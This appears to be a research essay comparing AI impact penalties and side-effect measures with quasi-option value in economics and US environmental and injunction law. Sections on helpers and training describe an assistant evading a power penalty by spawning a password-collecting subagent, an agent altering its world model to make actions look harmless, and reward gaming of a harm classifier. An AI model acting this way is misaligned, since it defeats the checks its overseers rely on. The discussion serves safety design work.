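Suppose someone owns a wild valley and can build on it now or leave it alone. Building pays 10 million dollars in each of two periods, or 20 million in total, and cannot be undone. Leaving the valley alone pays 6 million in the first period. In the second period, the wild valley will be worth either 25 million or nothing, with equal probability, depending on whether a plant that grows there yields a medicine.

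If the owner won't find out about the plant in time, the wild valley is worth 6 + 12.5 = 18.5 million on average, so building is better. But suppose the owner will find out just before the second period and can still build then. The owner will keep the valley wild if the plant is useful and build if it isn't, so waiting is worth

$$6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 25 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = 23.5$$

Waiting is now worth 3.5 million more than building, although the payoffs and the odds are the same as before. The 5 million difference between 18.5 and 23.5 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Economists add "quasi" because "option value" can also mean what people would pay to keep access to something, whether or not they expect to learn more.

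If $b$ is the uncertain later value of the wild valley and $d$ is what building would pay in the second period, then

$$\text{quasi-option value} = \mathbb{E}[\max(b, d)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[b],\, d)$$

The first term is the average result when the owner chooses after learning $b$, here 17.5 million. The second is the result when the owner has to choose beforehand, here 12.5 million. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the information. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since this owner cares only about averages.

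An owner who compares only ordinary expected values could still make the right choice by subtracting 5 million from the value of building. That leaves 15 million, which is less than 18.5 million. The deduction is in effect an impact penalty whose size is calculated rather than found by trial and error.

An owner who has already included the value of learning in the value of waiting shouldn't also subtract it from the value of building. Suppose the wild valley pays only 2 million in the first period. Waiting and learning is then worth 19.5 million and building is worth 20 million, so the owner should build. If the owner also deducts 5 million from building for the lost chance to learn, building falls to 15 million and waiting wrongly looks better. An agent whose planning already accounts for asking questions and using the answers would make the same mistake if it also applied a full penalty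 for lost options.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the original example, an owner without information would build and earn 20 million, so the information is worth only 3.5 million. Hanemann found that some of the results must be modified when the owner can build on any part of the valley instead of all or none of it.

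### When waiting isn't worth it

The argument depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and learning together. If someone could restore the valley perfectly and at no cost, the owner should build at once and restore it later if the plant proved useful, earning 10 + 17.5 = 27.5 million. The owner could then act on what they learned whether or not they had built, so learning would be no reason to wait.

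The other conditions also affect the answer. In each row below, building now is still worth 20 million:

| Situation | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner learns the truth | 23.5 | 5 | Wait |
| The owner gets a forecast that is right 80% of the time | 21 | 2.5 | Wait |
| The forecast is right 60% of the time | 18.5 | 0 | Build |
| The owner learns the truth, but the wild valley pays only 2 at first | 19.5 | 5 | Build |
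| The permit to build expires after the first period | 18.5 | 0 | Build |

A forecast that is right 60% of the time is worthless here because it gives the owner no reason to change the decision. Even after bad news, the wild valley still has a 40% chance of being worth 25 million, which averages 10 million, the same as building. Waiting is the better choice only if the forecast is right more than 72% of the time.

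In the last row, not building is irreversible too. The OECD makes a similar point about spending on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Money spent on protecting the environment can be just as hard to recover.

Sunstein bases a version of the precautionary principle on this reasoning. The principle calls for protective measures before anyone has proved that a danger is real. Sunstein objects that strong forms give no guidance, because protective measures create risks of their own. Under his narrower version, regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. The owner of the valley pays 4 million for such an option, the income lost by not building in the first period.

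This argument fits climate change better than extinction, because people will learn more about the damage from climate change. Someone who objects to losing a species because money can't replace it may have nothing further to learn. The law has had to price such losses in other ways.

### Seals worth 15 dollars each

The Superfund law of 1980 requires polluters in the United States to pay damages for the natural resources they injure. The Department of the Interior wrote rules for calculating these damages, and ten states, three environmental groups and several industry bodies challenged the rules. A federal appeals court decided the case, *State of Ohio v. United States Department of the Interior*, in 1989.

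Interior's rules set damages at the cost of restoring a resource or the value of its lost uses, whichever was less. The judges imagined a spill that killed a colony of fur seals. The lost use value would be the price of their pelts, about $15 each, whatever it cost to restore the colony. The court struck down the rule because Congress had meant restoration cost to be the normal measure of damages. It left room for exceptions, such as when restoration is impossible or its cost is grossly disproportionate.

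The rules also ranked ways of measuring lost use. Market prices came first, and officials could count two other kinds of value only if they could find no use value at all:

- Option value is what people would pay to keep the chance of using a resource later. Someone with no plans to visit the Grand Canyon might pay to preserve it in case they change their mind.
- Existence value is what people would pay to know that a resource still exists, even if they never intend to use it.

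The judges held that Interior had misread the law. Both values reflect a benefit people get from the resource, so in principle both belong in the damages. The judges told Interior to consider letting officials add up every value they could reliably calculate, as long as they counted nothing twice.

The court let Interior discount future costs at 10% a year. At that rate, a restoration project due in 30 years counts as about $57,000 today if its cost stays at $1 million. But the judges agreed with the states that growing scarcity can raise restoration costs, and that officials should allow for any rise they can reasonably foresee. If the cost grows by 5% a year, the same project counts as about $248,000. An AI penalty with a discount factor needs the same correction, because the options that disappear late may be the only ones left by then.

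### Asking people for a price

The continued existence of a canyon has no market price, so the Interior Department allowed officials to estimate such values by contingent valuation, a survey that describes an imaginary market. An interviewer may ask how much a person would pay, raise or lower a bid until the person settles on a final price, or offer a single price to accept or refuse.

Industry groups argued that people exaggerate what they would pay when they don't actually have to. The court replied that better questions could deal with this, and cited research suggesting that people may also understate the amount if they think a high answer will raise their fees.

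The wording of the question can greatly change the result. In one study of goose-hunting licences cited in *Ohio*, actual payments came to 880,000 dollars. Hunters said they would pay a total of only 293,000 dollars for the licences but would want 1,411,000 dollars to sell them. Interior dropped questions about selling because they gave disproportionately high figures. That choice favours polluters, since the public is losing a river it had before the spill rather than buying one.

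The total also depends on who counts as affected. Another survey asked people what they would pay for a permit to visit the Texas refuge where whooping cranes spend the winter. At $7.13 per person, the total for 13.9 million Texans is about $99 million, although the opinion gives $109 million. The estimate for the whole country was $1.58 billion. Industry groups argued that the gap between the state and national totals proved the method unreliable. The judges answered that the law required the higher figure if people outside Texas had also lost something.

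That answer is right about the cranes, but a wider sample can't solve another problem with surveys, which is that people's answers may hardly change with the number of animals saved. *Natural Resources*, a Congressional Research Service report, discusses several critics of the method, including William Desvousges and colleagues. In their best-known experiment, people said they would pay on average 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, 78 dollars to save 20,000, and 88 dollars to save 200,000. The unreachability penalty has the same flaw, since it is no higher for a hundred broken vases than for one. A government panel that included Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1993 that surveys could give credible estimates if they followed strict rules. Surveys have done better at valuing recreation, where researchers can compare the answers with what people spend, than at valuing the mere existence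 of something.

Dana (2019) defends existence values as a basis for federal regulation. If destroying a canyon makes people in other states worse off, the harm crosses state borders just as smoke does. Dana cites survey results to answer the objection that nobody can measure such a loss. The surveys are good evidence that people care about places they will never visit, but the bird experiment casts doubt on whether the answers show how much they care.

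### Waiting to drill

Courts have also considered the value of learning. In 2012, two years after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Department of the Interior approved a five-year programme of up to 15 sales of offshore drilling leases. In the D.C. Circuit's *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), an environmental group argued that the department should have calculated the option value of delaying the sales.

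Judge Pillard, writing for the court, accepted the economic argument for waiting. While the government waits, drilling may become safer and cheaper, scientists learn more about the damage from fossil fuels, and renewable energy may reduce the need for oil. Delay therefore has a "tangible present economic benefit". But the group lost because nobody had an established method for calculating that benefit for offshore oil. Interior would have had to forecast progress in several technologies and quantify harms that nobody yet knew about. The court held that Interior only had to consider the benefit in words, though it added that ignoring a well-established method might have been irrational.

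Interior had acted on its unquantified judgment by scheduling sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort seas, off Alaska, late in the programme. In 2015 it cancelled both, citing low interest from industry. Michael Livermore, who argued the case for the environmental group, wrote in The Conversation that the court had rejected the "now-or-never fallacy" even though it left the programme in place.

Interior also found that waiting would harm the environment. If companies didn't drill offshore, Interior expected energy users to rely mainly on onshore drilling and tanker imports, which would pollute the air and coasts closer to where people live. It concluded that these substitutes would do at least as much environmental and social harm as the offshore drilling. The group disputed how Interior divided that harm among regions, but the D.C. Circuit found the method reasonable.

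Congress has since limited the government's freedom to wait. A law passed in 2025 requires 36 lease sales by 2040, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *11th National Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Draft Proposed Program* (2025) would add 34 more, including some in the Chukchi and Beaufort seas. The Bureau argues that a broad first proposal keeps its options open, since it can remove areas later. This option reasoning is fair at this early stage, because the government can't sell a lease that isn't in the approved programme. The same reasoning favours delay once the government would give up its power to refuse drilling by selling a lease.

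The Interior Department could consider the value of delay without giving it a number, but the designer of an impact penalty has to give it one, because anything missing from the formula counts as zero.

### What the AI measures charge for

Naiff and Goel express the main deviation measures in one general formula:

$$d = \sum_{r} w_r \, f\big(V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big)$$

Here $V_r(s)$ is how well the agent could pursue goal $r$ from state $s$, and $f$ determines whether the measure counts only losses or every change. The weight $w_r$ in effect sets how much a lost option adds to the penalty. Relative reachability has one goal for each state of the world and gives them all the same weight, so making a world without whooping cranes unreachable adds no more to the penalty than making a world with one paper clip fewer unreachable. With attainable utility, the designer chooses the goals. In Naiff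 and Goel's version, the penalty is the total change as a share of everything the agent could have achieved had it done nothing.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived the weights from one reason to care about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do a different task in the same place later. If it breaks a vase while crossing the room, it can't put flowers in that vase afterward.

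Their method assumes that one unknown task follows the present one and starts from whatever state the agent has left behind. In later task $i$, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal state $g_i$ and nothing for any other state. If it needs $N_i(s)$ steps to get there from state $s$, the task is worth $V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$, which is the same as the reachability of $g_i$. While working on the present task, the agent receives a bonus at each step $T$:

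$$\text{bonus} = \beta D\,\big[F(1)\,V_1(s_T) + F(2)\,V_2(s_T) + \cdots\big]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends. Before then, it is $1-\gamma$, the assumed chance at each step that the current task stops and the next one begins.

On its own, this bonus would make the agent save the sushi from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent, which has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode. Both agents set off for the goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The task's value becomes

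$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{M}\big]$$

where $M$ is the number of steps needed by whichever agent is further from the goal.

Suppose the second agent is two steps from a goal. If the real agent is five steps away, the task is worth $0.99^5$, or about 0.95, instead of $0.99^2$, or 0.98. If the real agent is one step away, it has to wait for the second agent, so the task is still worth 0.98. The agent can lose by making later tasks harder than they would have been, but can't gain by making them easier. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the second agent's world, no task involving the sushi can succeed, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

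In a world without chance, this bonus gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Here, though, the equal weights amount to a prediction that people are equally likely to want each possible state of the world next.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in several gridworlds. Besides the vase and box worlds, they used a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and can get to them faster by pushing boxes against walls, where they stay stuck. The coins disappear when the agent takes them, so the task itself is irreversible. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode:

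| Agent's bonus | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Later tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for being able to return to the start is the special case in which $F$ puts all its weight on the starting state. Once the agent takes a coin, it loses that bonus for good and has no reason to spare the boxes. The neural network made larger worlds feasible, but with three coins the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as it would have without a bonus.

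The researchers set $\beta$ to the highest of eight values at which the agent could still earn full reward on its task, or 90% of it with the neural network. Unlike their 2018 method, this needs no hidden score for good behaviour. But it makes the penalty for a lost option depend on how much reward the present task offers, not on what the option is worth to anyone.

### Learning that always arrives in time

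The later-tasks bonus has an assumption about learning built into it. The agent finds out which task people want before it has to act, and then follows the best policy for that task. If it had to commit itself without knowing the task, it would have to choose one policy for all of them, and could never do better:

$$\sum_i F(i) \max_\pi V_i^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^{\pi}(s)$$

The gap between the two sides has the same form as the quasi-option value of the valley. Suppose a later task is equally likely to need a wild valley or a built one, and ignore travel time. From the wild valley the agent can do either task, so the left side is 1. After building, it can do only one, so the left side is 0.5. The penalty for building is therefore 0.5. But if the agent will never learn which task matters, it can serve only one of the two possibilities even from the wild valley, so building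 loses nothing.

Relative reachability and attainable utility make the same assumption, because they also use the best policy for each goal separately. The assumption is reasonable for an office assistant whose users bring it new tasks every day. But it overstates the value of keeping samples that no laboratory will ever test.

A planner can use a narrower set of tasks when it knows roughly what people will ask for. *Anticipatory Planning (2023)* describes a robot that has to put block A in a red area, then block B in a blue one. A short-sighted planner clears the red area by moving another block into the blue area, then has to move it again for the second task. A planner that estimates how much effort future tasks will take spends slightly more on the first task to put that block where it won't be in the way. The tests drew each sequence of ten tasks at random from a set of plausible ones,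 which is far more informative than treating every arrangement of blocks as equally likely.

### One car park or 98?

Equal weights can also reverse an agent's priorities when a designer describes one option in more detail than another. Suppose a piece of land could become a wood, a playground or a car park, and an agent must lay a drain across it by one of two routes. One route would rule out the wood because of the roots, and the other would rule out the car park because of the weight of the cars.

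With three possible states, each route closes off one third of them. Now suppose the description distinguishes 98 car parks, which differ only in how the spaces are painted. There are 100 states, and ruling out the car park closes off 98 of them:

| Penalty for ruling out | The car park | The wood |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, three states | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Equal weights, 98 kinds of car park | 0.98 | 0.01 |
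| Random goals, three states | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Random goals, 98 kinds of car park | 0.323 | 0.0001 |
| One third for each use, however many versions | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The agent was indifferent before the change. Afterwards it would give up the wood to protect the car park, although the land and the people who use it are the same. Attainable utility with random goals has the same problem, because a car park with 98 versions has 98 chances of containing the best state.

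The last row avoids this by giving each use a fixed weight and dividing that weight among its versions. If the car park gets a third of the total weight, each of its 98 versions gets 1/294. But someone has to decide which states are versions of the same use. Most people would group car parks by use and ignore the paint, yet the paint matters if it marks the only spaces for disabled drivers.

### Whose later tasks count?

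Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning $F$ from human feedback. Their method gives one point for every task, so even a perfect forecast of later tasks would leave out how much each one matters. A family may have a 1% chance of asking for its old photographs this year and a 50% chance of asking for last month's shopping list. A designer could replace $F(i)$ with $F(i)\,u_i$, where $u_i$ is how much people would lose if the agent couldn't do task $i$. If the photographs are worth 10,000 dollars and the list is worth 1 dollar, their weights become 100 and 0.5.

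Counting past requests would be an easy way to estimate $F$, but it would repeat the flaw in Interior's rules. An option that nobody has used yet would get no weight, and neither would a species that people value without using it. Equal weights at least give some value to a world that still contains the cranes. A designer could also add goals that no user will ever request, such as "the cranes are alive", and set their weights by survey, though this would bring in the usual problems with surveys.

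The designer also has to decide how to combine different people's needs. If $F_k(i)$ is the chance that person $k$ will need task $i$ next, the combined weight is

$$F(i) = \sum_k \alpha_k F_k(i)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight given to person $k$, and these weights add up to 1. Suppose nine people walk into an office five days a week, and a tenth comes in once a week by wheelchair and needs the ramp. Counting arrivals gives the ramp a weight of 1 in 46, or about 2%. Counting each person equally gives it 10%. If only the manager's needs count, and the manager takes the stairs, it gets nothing. The whooping crane survey raised the same question, and the judges looked to the purpose of the law to answer it, not to the survey.

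Even good weights don't help when other people lose an option that the agent keeps, as when the robot locked every office door and kept the key. If a robot blocked the ramp, the designer would have to calculate $V_i$ from what the wheelchair user could still do to count that person's loss.

An agent could also change the weights by changing what people ask for. If it handles one kind of task slowly, people may stop asking for it. A system that learns the weights from past requests would then lower the weight on that task, and the agent could destroy the option for only a small penalty. The designer can reduce this risk by using requests from before the agent was deployed and by asking people what they would miss.

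## Can standards applied by judges become penalties computed by machines?

Courts routinely ask people what they would miss, and anyone who stands to lose something can say so before the judge decides. During training, a reward function has to return a number for every action, perhaps millions of times, and nobody can speak beforehand or dispute the numbers. So it matters how much of the law's success comes from its definitions, which a designer can copy, and how much from the procedure around them.

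### What a court has

Suppose the tenant whose rooms cooled to 17°C takes the landlord to court. The tenant describes the effects of the cold, and the landlord produces the lease as evidence of what each side is entitled to. The judge orders 20°C for two weeks and asks both sides to return with temperature records. If the order is a mistake, the landlord can appeal at once, without waiting for the trial. Bray sees immediate appeals as a check on judges' attachment to their first impressions, because an early error can distort the rest of a case.

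The judge also has discretion after hearing the facts, and can order heating for only the bedrooms even if neither side suggested it. Bray notes that appeals courts sometimes tell trial judges not to accept an all-or-nothing choice from the parties.

Judges usually have to give reasons for their decisions too. Kolt and colleagues point out that reasons help the public oversee decisions it could not watch being made. If a machine produces only a penalty of 0.7, the tenant has no reasoning to challenge.

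But courts hear mainly from the parties. Other tenants may be just as cold, but the judge learns about them only if one side has a reason to mention them. Bray lists this among the predictable biases of preliminary injunctions. A penalty can at least cover everyone the designer thought of, including people who can't afford a lawyer.

### Rules and standards

"Drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, which leaves a judge to decide, after learning what happened, what care was reasonable. Irreparable harm and the balance of hardships are standards.

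Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they give bad results in cases nobody foresaw. Kolt and colleagues mention a driver who breaks the speed limit in a medical emergency. The law can excuse some breaches through a necessity defence, which is itself a standard. An agent with a fixed penalty for speeding has no such defence unless its designer anticipated the emergency.

A penalty has to work like a rule because the designer chooses the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight before the agent faces the case. Bray lists conditions under which a judge's early prediction is less likely to be wrong, and they also suggest where it is safe to fix a penalty in advance. The conditions are that the facts need little investigation, the questions are not new, the answer doesn't depend on the details, judges tend to agree, and the law is a rule rather than a standard. A robot that moves identical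 crates around a warehouse meets most of these conditions, while an assistant with access to a family's files meets almost none.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that legal commands to machines no longer need to be translated into code, because current AI systems can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. A designer could therefore tell a language model to avoid irreparable harm and let it work out what that means in each case. Legal scholars once assumed that translation was necessary, and the paper quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey making this point about injunctions.

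This makes the penalty more flexible, but the designer still chooses in advance which model will judge. If that model misapplies "irreparable", it will make the same mistake in every similar case, and an appeal to another copy of it would probably fail. The person who lost the photographs also needs some way to bring the appeal.

### Whose values define damage?

Lindner and colleagues divide an ideal reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat everything else. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the second part. It relies on the idea that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so they are likely to dislike a large change.

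Their main objection is that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is good or bad. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose each batch earns 20 points, and the AI can choose a reaction that releases 2 kg of poison or one that releases 10 kg of oxygen. With a penalty of $\beta$ per kilogram, the totals are $20 - 2\beta$ and $20 - 10\beta$. The poisonous reaction scores higher at every $\beta$ above zero, and once $\beta$ passes 10, the AI stops production. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if that cost nothing.

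Attainable utility can reflect a preference for clean air if the designer includes suitable auxiliary goals. Lindner and colleagues reply that choosing those goals brings back the original difficulty of writing down what people want.

Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on values, but expect impact to be easier to learn than the values themselves. People who disagree about whether an invasion is right can agree that it is a major event. A designer can also overestimate impact and lose only some performance. When people disagree about how large an impact is, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest rating anyone gives.

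That last suggestion would work badly in a large group. If each of 50 people has a 2% chance of wrongly rating a harmless action as serious, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Courts avoid this by requiring more than an objection. Bray would have judges refuse an injunction unless the plaintiff raises a serious question on the merits, and the plaintiff must also show that harm is likely.

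Turner replies that designers should measure lost ability rather than changes in the world. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change but would matter to no one. A broken vase matters because somebody wanted it whole. On this account, an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want.

Power is useful for almost any goal, so Turner conjectures that agents with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power. If so, discouraging an agent from gaining power would protect people's abilities without a designer having to specify them or list everyone's wants. This argument is plausible for takeovers, but it doesn't help with the chemical plant, which can poison a river without becoming more powerful.

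The law also treats harm as a loss to someone, but it gets its values from the people affected and from legislatures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) comes close to this view by treating side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, or harms to other people. If everyone likes a side effect, the agent needn't avoid it. At the plant, the designer could base the weight for each substance on legal pollution limits. That largely meets the objection where lawmakers have already studied the harm, but no statute sets a value for one family's photographs.

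### The agent that builds a helper

Turner's proposal measures the agent's own power, so an agent can get around it by building a helper, or subagent, that it doesn't control. Stuart Armstrong examines this weakness in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. For example, an office assistant penalised for gaining access to more systems could write a program that collects passwords under a separate account. The assistant's own access wouldn't change, so a measure of its abilities would show little or no impact. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could get the same result by persuading a person to act for it.

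The stepwise inaction baseline makes this easier. One step after the assistant starts the program, the program exists in both the actual world and the baseline. If the assistant then does nothing, the two worlds are identical, and any deviation measure gives zero whatever the program does. The penalty can apply only at the step when the assistant starts the program, and that requires a rollout that predicts what the program will do.

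With the inaction baseline, the program never exists in the comparison world, so a measure that compares the two worlds directly will register the stolen passwords. Measuring the assistant's own abilities can still miss them.

Helpers don't defeat a penalty for lost abilities, but Naiff and Goel point out that this penalty, too, weakens as the agent becomes more powerful. A sufficiently powerful agent can make drastic changes and still be able to reach every goal on the list.

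Under Rule 65, an injunction binds a party's employees and agents, along with anyone else who knows about the order and acts in concert with them, so a defendant can't evade an order against demolition by hiring a builder. A designer could apply the same rule to an AI agent's helpers by measuring the combined abilities of the agent and everything it has created or recruited. The stolen passwords would then count as the assistant's gain. Helpers would be hard to detect, though. A court can use messages and testimony to establish who acted together, but the program computing the penalty would have to recognise each helper when the agent creates it.

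### Putting impact fourth

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deals with helpers by requiring each one to inherit its maker's objectives. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five objectives, in order of priority:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
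4. preserve the ability to achieve a range of other goals, using attainable utility
5. do the task

Each objective has a weight $\alpha$ (alpha), and the gaps between the weights are large enough to stop the agent from sacrificing a higher objective for a lower one. For impact and the task, the condition is

$$\alpha_4\,|c| > 2B\,\alpha_5$$

where $B$ limits how good or bad the task's outcome can be, and $|c|$ can be read as the smallest impact that the ranking must prevent. If $B$ is 10, $\alpha_5$ is 1 and $|c|$ is 0.1, then $\alpha_4$ must be above 200. An impact of 0.1 then costs more than 20 points, which is the most that the task could gain.

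This replaces trial and error over $\beta$ with a calculation, but it also rules out most trade-offs. If breaking eggs counts as an impact of 0.1, no omelette can justify breaking them. The approval requirement doesn't help, because it makes the agent wait without changing its proposal, which will be not to cook. A ranking suits *TVA v. Hill*, where Congress had already put the species first, but not *Winter*, where the Supreme Court weighed the two sides.

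The proposal also has a baseline problem. Nayebi defines the no-op in the impact calculation as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the agent compares the next state with the present one. In the sushi restaurant, the customer's meal would count as a change, which would give the agent a reason to prevent it.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the chance of violating the safety objectives stays within a limit proportional to the errors in learning and planning. The theorem for many decisions is much narrower than it looks. It requires every safety margin to exceed

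$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

The margin for impact is smaller than $\alpha_4$, which is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$ because it is the smallest of the four safety weights. Both conditions can hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which makes a reward one step away worth less than a ninth of the same reward now. Turner and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.996 in their off-switch experiment. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to agents that plan far ahead.

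Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever break the safety conditions. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Law-following AI and legal alignment

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should have legal duties of their own and refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Hernandez Delgado (2025) writes in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the central innovation is that an agent could have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a meeting in August 2025 (Institute for Law & AI, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026).

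Kolt and colleagues' idea of legal alignment is broader. An AI system might obey legal rules, use legal methods to interpret unclear instructions, or follow structures such as the law of agency, which governs people who act for others.

Neither proposal develops a role for irreparable harm. The headings in *Law-Following AI* cover agents' duties, the reasons for them and their enforcement, but none concerns injunctions. Kolt and colleagues' glossary explains 13 legal terms, including "tort" and "fiduciary duty", but not "injunction" or "irreparable harm".

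One likely reason is that these proposals concentrate on what the law permits, whereas irreparable harm helps a court decide what to do before it knows who is right. An agent that follows the law would obey an order not to demolish a house, but without one it might never consider that the house couldn't be restored. Much irreversible damage is also lawful, so an agent needs more than legal compliance. Kolt and colleagues themselves call legal alignment a "lower bound".

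The doctrine could still help a law-following agent that is unsure what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases, and the Leubsdorf-Posner rule could help them decide which actions to delay until they get an answer. If an agent estimates a 10% chance that it has no right to publish a customer's data, and asking a lawyer would take one day, it should wait, because nobody can take the data back once it is published.

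### As a formula in the reward

The most direct way to use the doctrine is to write it into the penalty. To do this, the designer needs a baseline, along with independent estimates of how likely each action is to be unwanted and how much people would permanently lose.

Even a sensible formula may be hard to tune. Lindner and colleagues describe the usual method as starting with a high penalty weight $\beta$ and lowering it until the agent does its task. Suppose the agent is safe and useful only when $\beta$ is between 3.2 and 3.6. A designer who lowers it by 1 at a time will see an idle agent at 4 and a harmful one at 3, and may conclude that no good setting exists.

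The agent's predictions are another weak point. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent has an incentive to alter its own model of the world to make its actions appear harmless, and they found little research on this problem in impact penalties. Turner also cautions that rewards shape an agent's habits during training and don't necessarily become its goals. A trained agent may therefore not consult the penalty at all in an unfamiliar case.

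The gridworld and SafeLife experiments show that penalties can reduce side effects in simulations. But those penalties were based on reachability and attainable utility, which don't depend on whether a remedy would be adequate. No published experiment appears to test a penalty based on the legal definition of irreparable harm.

### As examples for a learned judgment

A designer could train a model on examples of harm that courts found reparable or irreparable, instead of writing a formula. Kolt and colleagues describe research that builds collections of past decisions to guide AI systems in new cases. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact. Such a model might learn to treat deleting family photographs differently from deleting an old software installer, even though the two deletions are equally permanent.

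Court decisions would need careful labelling before a model could learn from them. In the Canadian tobacco case, the companies lost even though their harm was irreparable, so a model trained only on who won would wrongly learn to treat that harm as reparable. Reported cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because people rarely sue over minor losses such as a broken mug. Judges also disagree about whether to consider the individual animal or the species when lynx are trapped, so their decisions don't give a model one consistent answer to learn.

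An agent may also learn to satisfy the classifier without avoiding the harm. Kolt and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They warn that developers who train systems to do well on legal tests could inadvertently produce systems that break the law in hard-to-detect ways. They recommend adding tests that look for cases the standard ones miss.

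The evidence on labels is discouraging, since Sufi's reversibility ratings matched the original labels for only about half of the tools reviewed. Labeling whether a remedy is adequate should be even harder, because adequacy also depends on what the loss means to the person who suffers it.

### As a reason to stop and ask

An agent could also use the doctrine to decide when to pause. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact score as a sign that the designer should give feedback, rather than subtracting the score from the reward. The score then doesn't need to be exact, as long as serious cases rank above trivial ones. Similarly, under the law of agency, human agents sometimes have a duty to ask the person they act for to clarify an instruction. Kolt and colleagues propose measuring how often AI assistants ask for such clarification.

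Pausing requires a safe way to wait and a person with the time and authority to answer. A car on a winding road may have neither. The person who answers may also not be the one who would be harmed, as when an employer approves deleting customers' records. A court would let the customers object, so an agent's procedure would need to include someone to speak for them.

Approval protects people only if they consider each request properly. Nayebi shows that an agent can accept correction perfectly and still do more harm than good. The proof that Nayebi's own design is beneficial assumes the person stops the agent whenever an action seems likely to turn out worse than shutting the agent down. Someone who approves requests in batches, as Sufi did with most of the tool ratings, doesn't meet that assumption.

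Evidence from software agents is mixed. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule would have paused every attack they could trace to an action, but it would also have produced many approval requests. Kang and colleagues' gate also blocked returns that customers may have been entitled to make. These tests concern permission and reversibility, so they provide little evidence of how well an agent could judge whether a later remedy would be adequate.

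A learned classifier is safer as a trigger for human review than as part of the reward. Suppose it catches 95% of irreparable actions and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 would be irreparable, a person receives 117 requests for review, and one irreparable action goes ahead without review. If the same classifier sets the penalty during training, the agent can get more reward by choosing the kind of action the classifier misses, and could learn to do so repeatedly.
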